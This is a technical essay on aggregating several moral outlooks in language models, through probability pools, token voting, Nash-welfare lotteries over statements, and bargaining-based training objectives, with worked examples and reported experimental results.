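H(p) is the entropy of p, which measures how varied its replies are. Nash welfare averages each outlook's score over the lottery before taking the logarithm, whereas the logarithmic pool takes the logarithm of each reply's probability before averaging. Apart from the entropy bonus, the pool maximises expected choiceworthiness, with log-probability as the common scale.

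Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive the logarithmic pool by adding up weighted log-probabilities. They describe the linear pool as random dictatorship and prove that it can never make one party better off without making another worse off. They prove the same for the logarithmic pool when two parties disagree about two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, every party can gain under the logarithmic pool.

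These theorems compare the pool with the distribution each party would use if it decided alone. In the doctor's case, each outlook's average log-probability is −0.66 when its own model writes the reply, −1.66 under the logarithmic pool and −2.10 under the linear pool. By this measure, both outlooks do better under the logarithmic pool than under the lottery, although neither does as well as it would alone.

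Pooling can improve on deciding alone mainly by making choices less random, rather than through compromise. Suppose both models give silence a probability of 0.79, while one gives the lie 0.20 and the truth 0.01 and the other does the reverse. The pool raises the probability of silence to 0.90, and the average log-probability that each outlook gives the chosen option rises from −0.55 to −0.53. But either outlook could reach −0.24 alone by always choosing silence.

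### Merging one token at a time

A model can give far too many possible replies to list, so most programs merge the models' probabilities for the next token, add a token to the text, and repeat. Both pools behave differently when applied this way than when applied to whole replies.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, prove that sampling from the average of several models' next-token probabilities is equivalent to picking one model at random for each token. Because only one model has to run at a time, their method was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running them all, with closely matching results. If each model represents a moral outlook, the outlook can change in the middle of a sentence unless the program updates the weight it gives each model as the text grows. Drawing one model at the start and letting it finish avoids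 this problem with less computation.

The logarithmic pool also favors vague openings. Suppose the models' middle reply is a sentence that begins with "It" instead of silence. After that word, the comfort model continues with "is fine" and the duty model with "is wrong", each with probability 0.99. Merging token by token selects "It" 64% of the time, and the choice between the two continuations is then random. Merging whole replies would give "It is fine" and "It is wrong" a combined probability of only 26%, because each is unlikely under one of the models.

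In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this effect in a real model. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities to find people who are both physicists and authors. Token-by-token merging gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". They also scored the completions under a prompt that asked directly for such a person. These scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the log-probabilities from whole-text merging, but only 0.09 with those from token-by-token merging.

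The remedy is to keep several unfinished texts at once, ten in the main experiments. The program weights each text by how well it scores under all the models, and from time to time it copies the promising ones and drops others. The results approach those of the whole-text pool as the number of texts grows.

On tasks such as writing database queries and sorting words, Chan and colleagues found that products did better than averages and usually better than the best single model. An average over whole texts can't beat its best member, because its expected accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies. These results are weaker support for using products on moral questions. When two models are trying to write the same correct query, they make different mistakes, and multiplying their probabilities filters out many of them. When the comfort and duty models differ about a lie, multiplying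 filters out the responses that are central to each outlook.

### Letting the models vote on tokens

Peters suggests replacing the pools with a vote on each token. Each model approves every token to which it assigns a probability above some threshold, and a proportional rule selects one. Phragmén's rule, for example, favours models that have won less often so far. Peters says the method could be used to write compromise documents for committees, with one model for each member, or to answer ethical questions, with one model for each ethical framework. He did not build it, and he listed several problems with it.

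One question is what the models should vote on. If they vote on tokens, a low-weight model may start a sentence and lose control of it halfway through. Giving each model a proportional share of the tokens also wouldn't give it a proportional share of the decision, because most tokens in an answer are uncontroversial, while a single "not" can reverse its verdict. If they vote on whole sentences, each model can complete its sentence, but two models will rarely propose the same one even when they agree, so the vote would miss most of their agreement.

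The models may also drift from their outlooks because each one reads the text produced so far. In Peters's example, a model told to use as many emojis as possible loses the vote for hundreds of tokens, and may then stop proposing emojis because they no longer fit the text. Similarly, once an answer begins "Yes, she may lie, because", even a duty model prompted to oppose lying could continue with a reason in favour of it. The votes would then reflect agreement about how to continue the text, although the outlooks still conflict over the lie. Peters doesn't know how large the effect is or how best to deal with it.

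Voting can also quickly become expensive through a commercial interface. Three models writing a 500-token answer could need 1,500 separate calls, each resending the whole text. Fu and colleagues' shortcut doesn't help, because voting requires every model's probabilities.

Peters also worried that models from different companies divide text into different tokens, but this problem now has workable solutions. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) makes the models agree on the visible text rather than on tokens, and Chan and colleagues combine models byte by byte. The problem doesn't arise when the same base model represents every outlook.

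### A lottery over complete statements

Choosing among complete texts avoids many of these difficulties. Blair and Larson (2025) do this in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, for groups of people who want a joint statement on a disputed issue. They represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's written opinion. The models could instead be prompted with moral outlooks.

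The possible statements form a tree. A reference model, which represents nobody in particular, generates a few likely first tokens, then a few continuations of each, until every branch ends in a complete statement. With three choices at each of four steps, the tree has 81 statements. Person i's utility for statement X is P_i(X), the probability that person i's model would generate X. This is the product of that model's next-token probabilities along the branch.

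The program then looks for the lottery p over statements that maximises

Σ_i log(Σ_X p(X) P_i(X))

This is Nash welfare with everyone weighted equally. Multiplying each logarithm by a weight would give the weighted version. The problem is convex, so any peak the computer finds is the highest one.

The lottery assigns probabilities to whole statements, but a program can still generate a statement token by token. At each step, it adds up the probabilities of all the statements that begin with the text so far. The probability of each possible next token is the share of that total belonging to statements that continue with that token. For example, if the lottery is split evenly between "Yes, she may lie" and "No, she must be honest", the first word is equally likely to be "Yes" or "No", and it determines every later word. Blair and Larson prove that this procedure reproduces the lottery exactly,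 so the text can't switch from one outlook to another halfway through a sentence.

They also prove that the lottery is in the ex-ante core, a standard of fairness that applies before the draw. A lottery is in the core if no group could leave with its share of the probability and make one of its members better off without making another member worse off. For example, a group containing 30% of the people would take 30% of the probability, and the remaining 70% would produce nothing of value to them.

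In the doctor's original example, the comfort outlook would score 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.345 by taking half the probability and always lying. Nash welfare gives it 0.35, so it would not gain by leaving. The linear pool gives it only 0.335 and the logarithmic pool 0.318, so neither is in the core by this measure.

The proof is short. Let U_i be person i's score under the Nash lottery, and let n be the number of people. At the maximum, moving a little probability to any statement X can't raise the sum of logarithms, which means that

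Σ_i P_i(X) / U_i ≤ n

The same must hold on average for any other lottery, with person i's score U′_i in place of P_i(X). A group of s people would leave only if (s/n) × U′_i were at least U_i for every member and greater for at least one. Their ratios U′_i / U_i would then add up to more than s × n/s = n, which is impossible.

Blair and Larson checked the result on an 81-statement tree, using artificial agents with preferences generated from random vectors. For every possible group, they calculated the largest factor by which the group could improve all its members' scores using its share of the probability. Under the Nash lottery this factor never rose above 1, however polarised the agents were. As polarisation grew, a uniform lottery over all statements and the single statement with the highest total utility both became steadily easier to block. The test confirms that the calculation works,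 but it involved no real text.

Trees of realistic size are too large for this method. Even with only two choices per token, there are about 10¹⁵ possible 50-token statements. Blair and Larson therefore suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at a time, which leaves far fewer statements in the tree. The core guarantee then applies only to the statements that remain. Blair and Larson prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, because the smaller tree may leave out the one statement everybody likes.

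That weakens one of their arguments for the method. They criticise systems such as the Habermas Machine, which drafts joint statements and puts them to a vote, for giving a language model hidden control over the agenda. But their reference model determines which statements enter the tree, so it also has a good deal of control over what the parties can agree on.

### Searching for one statement

Many groups need one statement rather than a lottery, so Blair and Larson drop the Nash product and look for the statement that is best for the worst-off person, measured by log-probability. This rule ignores weights, so in the doctor's example it selects silence whenever both models assign it a probability above 1%, even if one outlook has 99% of the credence.

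They searched the tree in two ways. Beam search keeps the four most promising unfinished statements at each step. Finite lookahead examines every continuation up to four tokens ahead, adds the first token of the best one and repeats. They tested both on three questions that people had discussed with the Habermas Machine: whether this is a golden age of democracy, whether Britain's ties to Europe should be stronger, and whether it is acceptable to eat animals. Llama 3.1 8B represented each of the four or five people in a group.

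Their measure is the statement's perplexity for the worst-off person, where lower is better. A perplexity of 2.87 means that this person's model assigned the statement's tokens a typical probability of 1/2.87, or about 0.35.

| Method | Worst-off person's perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four ordinary samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure run on Llama | 9.67 |
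| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

Beam search's large apparent lead over the Habermas Machine comes from a comparison that favours beam search. The search was designed to lower perplexity, and the same Llama model generated the statements, guided the search and scored the results. The original Habermas Machine used a different model and was designed to win people's approval.

In further tests, Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements and Llama only scored them. Beam search scored 10.16 and the Habermas procedure 12.48, while the best of five ordinary samples did better, at 7.67. Blair and Larson also had GPT-4.1 rank the statements from six methods on each person's behalf, and recorded the worst rank each method received. That rank averaged 3.33 for the best of 50 samples, 5.07 for beam search and 5.40 for the Habermas procedure. Most of beam search's advantage therefore disappears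 when a different model does the scoring, and choosing the best of many ordinary samples works better.

One of the winning statements also shows that a low perplexity can mean little. In the group that discussed democracy, two of the five people said that this is a golden age, but the statement that beam search found begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". Beam search still averaged a worst-off perplexity of 3.22 on this question, compared with 8.57 for the best of four samples, whose statement acknowledged both sides.

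Averaging over tokens can hide such a contradiction. Suppose a person's model gives 49 of a statement's 50 tokens a probability of 0.4 each, and the one token that contradicts the person's opinion a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is 2.8, compared with 2.5 without the contradiction. Once the contradicting token is in the text, even the model of a person who disagrees can easily predict the rest of the sentence.

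### Whether probability measures moral value

All these methods assume that an outlook's model gives a higher probability to texts that the outlook considers better. Blair and Larson found some evidence for this with 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements. Given a person's opinion, the model tended to assign higher probabilities to statements that person had rated higher. The correlation grew as the prompt included more of the opinion, but Blair and Larson describe it as somewhat low even with the full text.

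Training on human preferences doesn't guarantee a closer match between a model's probabilities and those preferences. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that most of the preference-trained models it tested gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in less than 60% of cases, when guessing would achieve 50%. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that people's judgements of a text's general quality rise with its probability up to a point and then fall, so the most likely sentences are surprisingly poor.

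Even if a model represented its outlook perfectly, it would be unclear how to interpret its probabilities. Earlier, the comfort outlook scored silence at 0.7, the lie at 1 and the truth at 0, and equal-weight bargaining selected silence. The comfort model's probability of 0.30 for silence may reflect the same opinion, since probabilities must sum to one and a good second choice can get a low probability when the first choice is better.

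Suppose each model's probabilities are proportional to exp(score / T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the samples are. At T = 1, silence has probability 0.351 and maximizes Nash welfare. At T = 0.5, its probability falls to 0.326, just under one third, and the coin toss maximizes Nash welfare again. The scores are the same in both cases, so the temperature alone determines whether the outlooks compromise. The logarithmic pool, however, ranks silence first at every temperature, because the logarithm undoes the exponential and recovers the scores.

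The number of ways to phrase a reply also matters. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability, so a correct answer can lose because it has many synonyms. If both of the doctor's models give silence 0.40, Nash welfare selects it. But if both models split that probability between two wordings at 0.20 each, neither wording beats the coin toss at 0.30, and Nash welfare no longer selects silence. The two pools don't have this problem, because the probabilities of the wordings still add up.

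Long texts are at a similar disadvantage. An extra sentence of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5, makes a statement about a million times less likely. If Nash welfare is calculated with probability as utility, the longer version would be worth about a millionth as much to everybody as the shorter one. Compromises often need qualifications, which add length, so short partisan statements would usually be chosen over them.

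A developer can partly correct for the effects of wording. The method in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the texts that express a preference for the same action, so that the total isn't split between different wordings. It also averages over several forms of the question.

Another correction is to compare each outlook's model with a neutral one. Blair and Larson take their utilities from *From r to Q* (2024), which treats a trained language model as an implicit record of rewards. But as *TreeBoN* (2024) explains, the implied reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and a reference model's. The ratio removes the effect of ordinary fluency. "This is a difficult decision" may have a probability of 0.01 both under the duty prompt and under no particular prompt, so its ratio is 1, which gives no sign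 that the duty outlook favors it. A specific argument for honesty might have a probability of 0.0001 without the prompt and 0.001 with it, a ratio of 10, even though it is still less likely than the generic sentence.

Blair and Larson's own tests suggest that the ratio picks out the relevant words. When they told a model it was morning, the largest change from the neutral prompt was at the word "pancakes" or "spaghetti". For a user who favoured stricter gun laws, it was at "more" or "less" before "strict".

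### A compromise or an average of wording

A blended text is a moral compromise if it recommends something that each outlook prefers to the lottery. The doctor's middle reply is a compromise because both outlooks prefer silence to a random draw. But the pools don't use the outlooks' scores. If both models assigned 0.30 to "It depends on the situation" instead of to silence, the logarithmic pool would still give it 64%, even though that reply wouldn't help the doctor decide.

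Merging probabilities favours noncommittal replies, since their phrases are likely under almost any prompt. Blair and Larson note that a search which looks only one token ahead tends to produce hedged text, and they added lookahead partly to prevent this. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for teaching people to find consensus. Because vague statements can win people's approval too, the system scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity.

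It would be safer to use the models' probabilities only to produce drafts. A program could group the drafts by the action they recommend, discard those that recommend nothing, and calculate a bargain from each outlook's stated scores for the remaining actions. Stated scores may be more reliable than scores taken from the probabilities. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that models' answer probabilities are usually much more concentrated than real people's opinions, and asking a model to state the distribution in percentages works better.

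## Training one model on a bargained objective

A system that uses delegates or decoding rules has to resolve the conflict between moral outlooks again for every answer. A developer can instead resolve it once, during training, and release a single model whose ordinary answers reflect the compromise. Training on human preferences already resolves such conflicts, but the standard method usually favours the majority.

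### How a pooled score favours the majority

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pools comparisons from all raters to fit one score to each answer, then trains the model to give high-scoring answers more often. In Peters's emoji example, 60% of raters prefer the answer without emojis, so it scores higher on every prompt. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer will never use an emoji.

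Gentler training still produces some of the answers the minority prefers. The standard scoring model sets the gap between two answers' scores at the logarithm of the odds, here log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × score). If the original model used emojis half the time, the trained model uses them in 40% of answers at β = 1, as a random draw would, and in under 2% at β = 10. But β = 1 does not always match the random draw. If the original model used emojis in only 10% of answers, the trained one uses them in about 7%. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace split votes with the majority's verdict before fitting the scores, which makes a 60:40 split look unanimous.

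Peters suggests that developers track each rater across prompts, but he warns that the proportional shares might still be lost when developers fit the scores or train the model on them. It is also unclear what raters are owed a share of, because their comparisons mix taste with judgements of quality. A 40% minority that mistakes a false answer for a true one has no obvious claim to 40% of the answers.

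Pooling can also make a compromise look no better than the other options. Suppose half the raters hold the doctor's comfort outlook, half hold her duty outlook, and each always picks the option that their outlook scores higher. Comfort raters prefer the lie to silence and duty raters prefer silence to the lie, so that pair ties, and so do the other two pairs. The lie, silence and the truth all get the same score. A model that chooses among them at random gives each outlook 0.57 on average, whereas silence would give each 0.7. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) opens with a case like this.

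The exact tie depends on raters always choosing the option they score higher. In the model of human choice behind Zhong and colleagues' bargaining method, people choose more consistently when the gap in scores is larger. Under this model, a comfort rater picks the lie over silence 57% of the time and a duty rater picks silence over the lie 67% of the time, so silence wins 55% of the pooled comparisons. Whether pooling finds the compromise therefore depends on how consistently people answer.

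Keeping each rater's data separate doesn't help if each rater supplies only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that a developer then can't tell an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, and so can't tell which of two answers has the larger Nash product. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, measured the harm from pooling preferences in a controlled, noise-free setting. Learning separate rewards for different kinds of preference raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But knowing more accurately what each group wants doesn't determine what a single shared model should do.

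### Training for proportional shares

One approach is to train the model to imitate the random draw. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that if 50.1% of people prefer the first of two answers, unrestrained RLHF always gives that answer, and if 0.2% of people then change their minds, it always gives the other. They want each answer's probability to be at least roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first.

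Random dictatorship does this perfectly, but they prove that no method can learn it from pooled comparisons alone. For example, half of one population might rank the doctor's three options in the order lie, silence, truth, while the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second population, half might rank them silence, lie, truth, and the other half the reverse. Every pair of options ties in both populations, so the pooled data are identical. But random dictatorship never selects silence in the first population and selects it half the time in the second.

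The method therefore works out which populations could have produced the data and builds a policy that is close to proportional for those populations. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each answer to each prompt. Some limits on the shares are easy to find. People who rank silence first prefer it to every other answer, so their share can't exceed the lowest percentage that silence gets in any comparison. With only two answers, as in the emoji example, the comparisons give the shares exactly.

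Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by lying. A group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where the two constants add up to 1. With γ₁ = 0.8, for example, a group with a 10% share could give its favourite a probability of at most 28%. They tested the method on recommendation tasks and language models.

This kind of proportionality counts only first choices, so a perfectly proportional model never selects an excellent compromise that is everybody's second choice. Such training protects a minority from being outweighed in a pooled score, but at best it reproduces the results of drawing one moral outlook at random.

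### Training on the product of gains

Zhong and colleagues train on a bargain instead. Their method learns a separate reward function for each group from that group's comparisons, then looks for the policy π that maximises

the average over prompts s of Π_m (R_m(s, π(s)) − R_m⁰(s))

R_m is group m's reward, and R_m⁰(s) is the disagreement point, set at the group's lowest reward for any answer to prompt s. The paper mentions the reward from an existing reference model as an alternative. Because the learned rewards contain errors, the method scores each policy by the smallest product consistent with the data, which discourages answers that few people have compared.

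They prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible product by at most a constant times

M × C × √(r²/n + (d r² log d + r log(M/δ)) / (Mn))

Here M is the number of groups, n the number of comparisons from each, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the bound. The proof assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the groups' weights vary in only r underlying ways, which lets the method pool data across groups. C measures how well the comparisons cover the relevant answers, including each group's worst answers as well as the best policy's. The worst answers matter because the method, unlike maximising the sum of rewards, has to estimate the disagreement point. The guarantee covers only errors in learning the rewards, so a large language model may still fail to reach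 the policy that scores highest on the objective.

The objective also differs from the weighted Nash formula in that it gives all groups equal weight and considers only policies that always give the same answer to a prompt. When two groups rank two answers in opposite ways, each answer leaves one group with no gain, so the product of the groups' gains is zero for both answers and they tie. The formula with lotteries would instead select between them by a coin toss.

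Multiplying within each prompt also rules out trades between prompts. Suppose the model receives Jenny's two choices as separate prompts: whether to kill one person or let two die, and where to give $1 million. In the first, killing gains the utilitarian outlook 1 point and common sense nothing, while letting two die gains common sense 19 points and the utilitarian outlook nothing. In the second, each option again benefits only one outlook, but the utilitarian outlook has more to gain. Every product is zero, so all four policies tie. If the developer instead adds up each outlook's gains across prompts before multiplying, letting two die and reducing extinction risk wins easily again, because that combination is good on both outlooks.

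The first version of Zhong and colleagues' paper assesses efficiency separately for each prompt. A later version uses each group's average reward over all prompts, so a group can accept a worse answer on one prompt in exchange for a better one on another. It also adds a simulation with 24 groups, three prompts and nine possible answers. Pooling everyone's comparisons left a large shortfall even at 3,000 comparisons per group, and weighting the groups equally didn't remove it. More data can't fix this, because a single score can't represent several conflicting ones.

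Developers can also apply bargaining to each small change to a model. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes how to add this to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. At each step, the algorithm calculates which change to the model would most improve each objective. It then adds these changes together, weighting them so that each objective's weight times its expected improvement from the combined change is about 1. Suppose the changes for two objectives point in unrelated directions, with sizes 10 and 1. Adding them without weights would move the model ten times as far in the first direction, but the bargaining weights of 0.1 and 1 move it equally far in both.

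This, like the formula, does not depend on the units used. However, the parties are training objectives, and the current model in effect serves as the disagreement point at every step. A series of small, fair steps needn't end at the policy with the largest product, and the result may depend on the starting point.

Bargaining rules other than Nash's product could also serve as an objective. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* compares Nash's product with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives all parties the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Suppose two parties divide a pie, and one is cautious, so its utility is the square root of its share. Nash's rule gives the cautious party a third of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 38%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule only partly answers Lloyd's complaint that bargaining penalises caution, since the cautious party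 still gets less than half.

### Moral outlooks competing in a trolley world

The 2021 conference paper *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* was an early attempt to train one agent under several moral outlooks, in a much simpler setting than language. Ecoffet and Lehman placed a small neural-network agent on a grid with a runaway trolley. The agent could do nothing, stand on a switch to divert the trolley, or push a large man in front of it.

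The first method, Nash voting, gives each outlook the same budget of votes to spend over an episode. At every step, each outlook votes for or against each possible action. The agent weights each vote by the credence in that outlook and takes the action with the highest total. Reinforcement learning trains each outlook to spend its budget for its own benefit.

When there was only one decision to make, both outlooks put all their votes on their favourite option, so the one with more credence always won, whatever the stakes. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the outlooks didn't yet know the stakes of the second, they began to save votes for it if the first mattered little. This resembles a trade between decisions, though neither outlook promises the other anything.

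Nash voting also missed an obvious compromise. In one version of the problem, the trolley is heading for a crowd of ten people, and the switch would divert it towards two.

| Outlook | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Duty-based | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best result for the utilitarian outlook and far from the worst for the other outlook. Nash voting almost never selected it. It did so occasionally when the outlooks had trained without knowing which opponent they would face, and so couldn't counter the opponent's votes exactly. The Nash bargaining solution, with each outlook's worst result as the disagreement point, selects diverting with certainty when the utilitarian credence is between 25% and 89%.

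Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, variance voting, prevents the outlooks from voting strategically. Each outlook's vote must equal its real scores, rescaled so that every outlook's scores have the same variance. If the rescaling uses only the three options in the table, this method diverts the trolley at credences between 23% and 88%, almost the same range as bargaining. In the experiments, it found the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close.

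But the method has the same weakness as other normalised scores. Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that would harm hundreds of people, which no agent following either outlook would press. The trained agent then did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The button increased the spread of utilitarian scores the most, so normalising them gave the utilitarian vote less weight on everything else. Nash voting was unaffected.

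These experiments used tiny worlds with hand-written scores, and each result came from a single training run. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describes later work on language models that combines the rewards of real groups through welfare or bargaining formulas. It warns that the results depend strongly on which formula a developer picks.

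### Two different ideas named after Nash

Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Nash bargaining is a separate idea from the same mathematician. The names are easy to confuse because many training methods, including Nash learning from human feedback, also refer to the equilibrium.

In Nash learning, two copies of a language model play against each other, and neither represents an outlook or a group. Both answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer to the other's. At equilibrium, no rival policy could win more than half of these comparisons.

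This is useful when the majority's preferences run in a circle. Suppose three equally weighted outlooks score three replies as follows:

| Outlook | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two thirds of people prefer reply A to reply B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that always gives A loses to one that always gives C. The only equilibrium is to give each reply a third of the time, as random dictatorship would.

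The equilibrium depends only on how many people prefer one reply to another, so it would stay the same if the first outlook scored B at 0.1 instead of 0.9. The bargain does depend on that score. With the disagreement point at zero, it gives B with probability 65%, C with probability 35%, and never A, because B is almost as good as A for the first outlook and far better for the second.

Nash learning and bargaining differ even more when there is no cycle. If the doctor's comfort outlook has weight 0.6, the lie beats both silence and the truth by 60 to 40, so Nash learning always chooses the lie, while bargaining chooses silence. Kim and colleagues show that Nash learning, like RLHF, gives a bare majority everything, which leaves the minority unprotected. However, Halpern and colleagues report that its guarantee about people's average welfare is close to the best possible for methods that use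 only anonymous comparisons.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes Best-of-Nash, which uses the same game without any training. The method draws several answers from an existing model, uses a second model to estimate which answer in each pair people would prefer, and samples an answer from the game's equilibrium. It involves no bargaining because no group has a reward or a disagreement point.

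Papers in this literature usually measure success by win rate. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, a practical method for approaching the equilibrium. In runs from 2024, the method raised a small Llama model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o also supplied example answers, rated the training data and judged the result. A single judge's ratings on one scale can't contain a cycle of preferences, and they don't measure how a minority fares.

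### What training gains and what it gives up

A trained policy can include trades across all the prompts a developer expects, which delegates in a single conversation can't make. It takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size. It can also give the same negotiated answer to everyone who asks, whereas delegates may reach a different deal each time or miss a good one. In Ali's bargaining games, even a proposer that was shown how many groups each plan would help offered mutual gains only about as often as random choice would have. An optimiser that compares the products directly shouldn't miss a mutual gain of this kind, if the learned rewards reflect it.

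Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model which scores answers by a limited set of features can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. A bargain calculated from such rewards could leave every group worse off than necessary.

Training also fixes the weight given to each outlook. If the developer's credences change, or a survey finds that an outlook has twice the expected support, the model has to be retrained. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided retraining by giving the agent its credences as an input and training it on many combinations of them. Cai and colleagues list language-model methods that accept a similar set of weights. These methods help only if the model has learned a good compromise for each set of weights, and someone still has to decide who may change the weights after release.

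A developer who prefers the lottery could also draw one outlook at the start of training and train the model on that alone. This avoids a fresh draw for every irreversible decision. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would be enough, because many teams would make their own draws and would have to draw again whenever their credences changed. If 1,000 teams each gave a weight of 0.1% to an outlook in favor of permanently shutting down the internet, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would draw it.

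Groups that know how training works have a reason to misreport their preferences. Cai and colleagues treat this as a central problem when several groups' preferences shape one model, and they list methods intended to make honest reporting worthwhile. In the earlier example, comfort's advocate gained by claiming that silence scored 0.4 instead of 0.7. Raters who only compare answers can misreport in the same way by choosing the lie over silence 65% of the time instead of 57%, and silence over the truth 60% of the time instead of 67%. This can be hard to detect because differences of that size look like ordinary variation between raters.

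The finished compromise is also hard to inspect. A debate between delegates leaves a transcript, and a calculated bargain leaves a table of scores, but a trained model's parameters don't record which group conceded which questions. Someone who gets a common-sense answer about killing can't see that the utilitarian group conceded that question in return for influence over donations. The developer could publish the groups' learned rewards, the weights and the disagreement point, along with each group's average score on new prompts under the trained model and under a random draw. Outsiders could then check whether every group had gained, though they would still have to trust that the learned rewards describe what the groups want.
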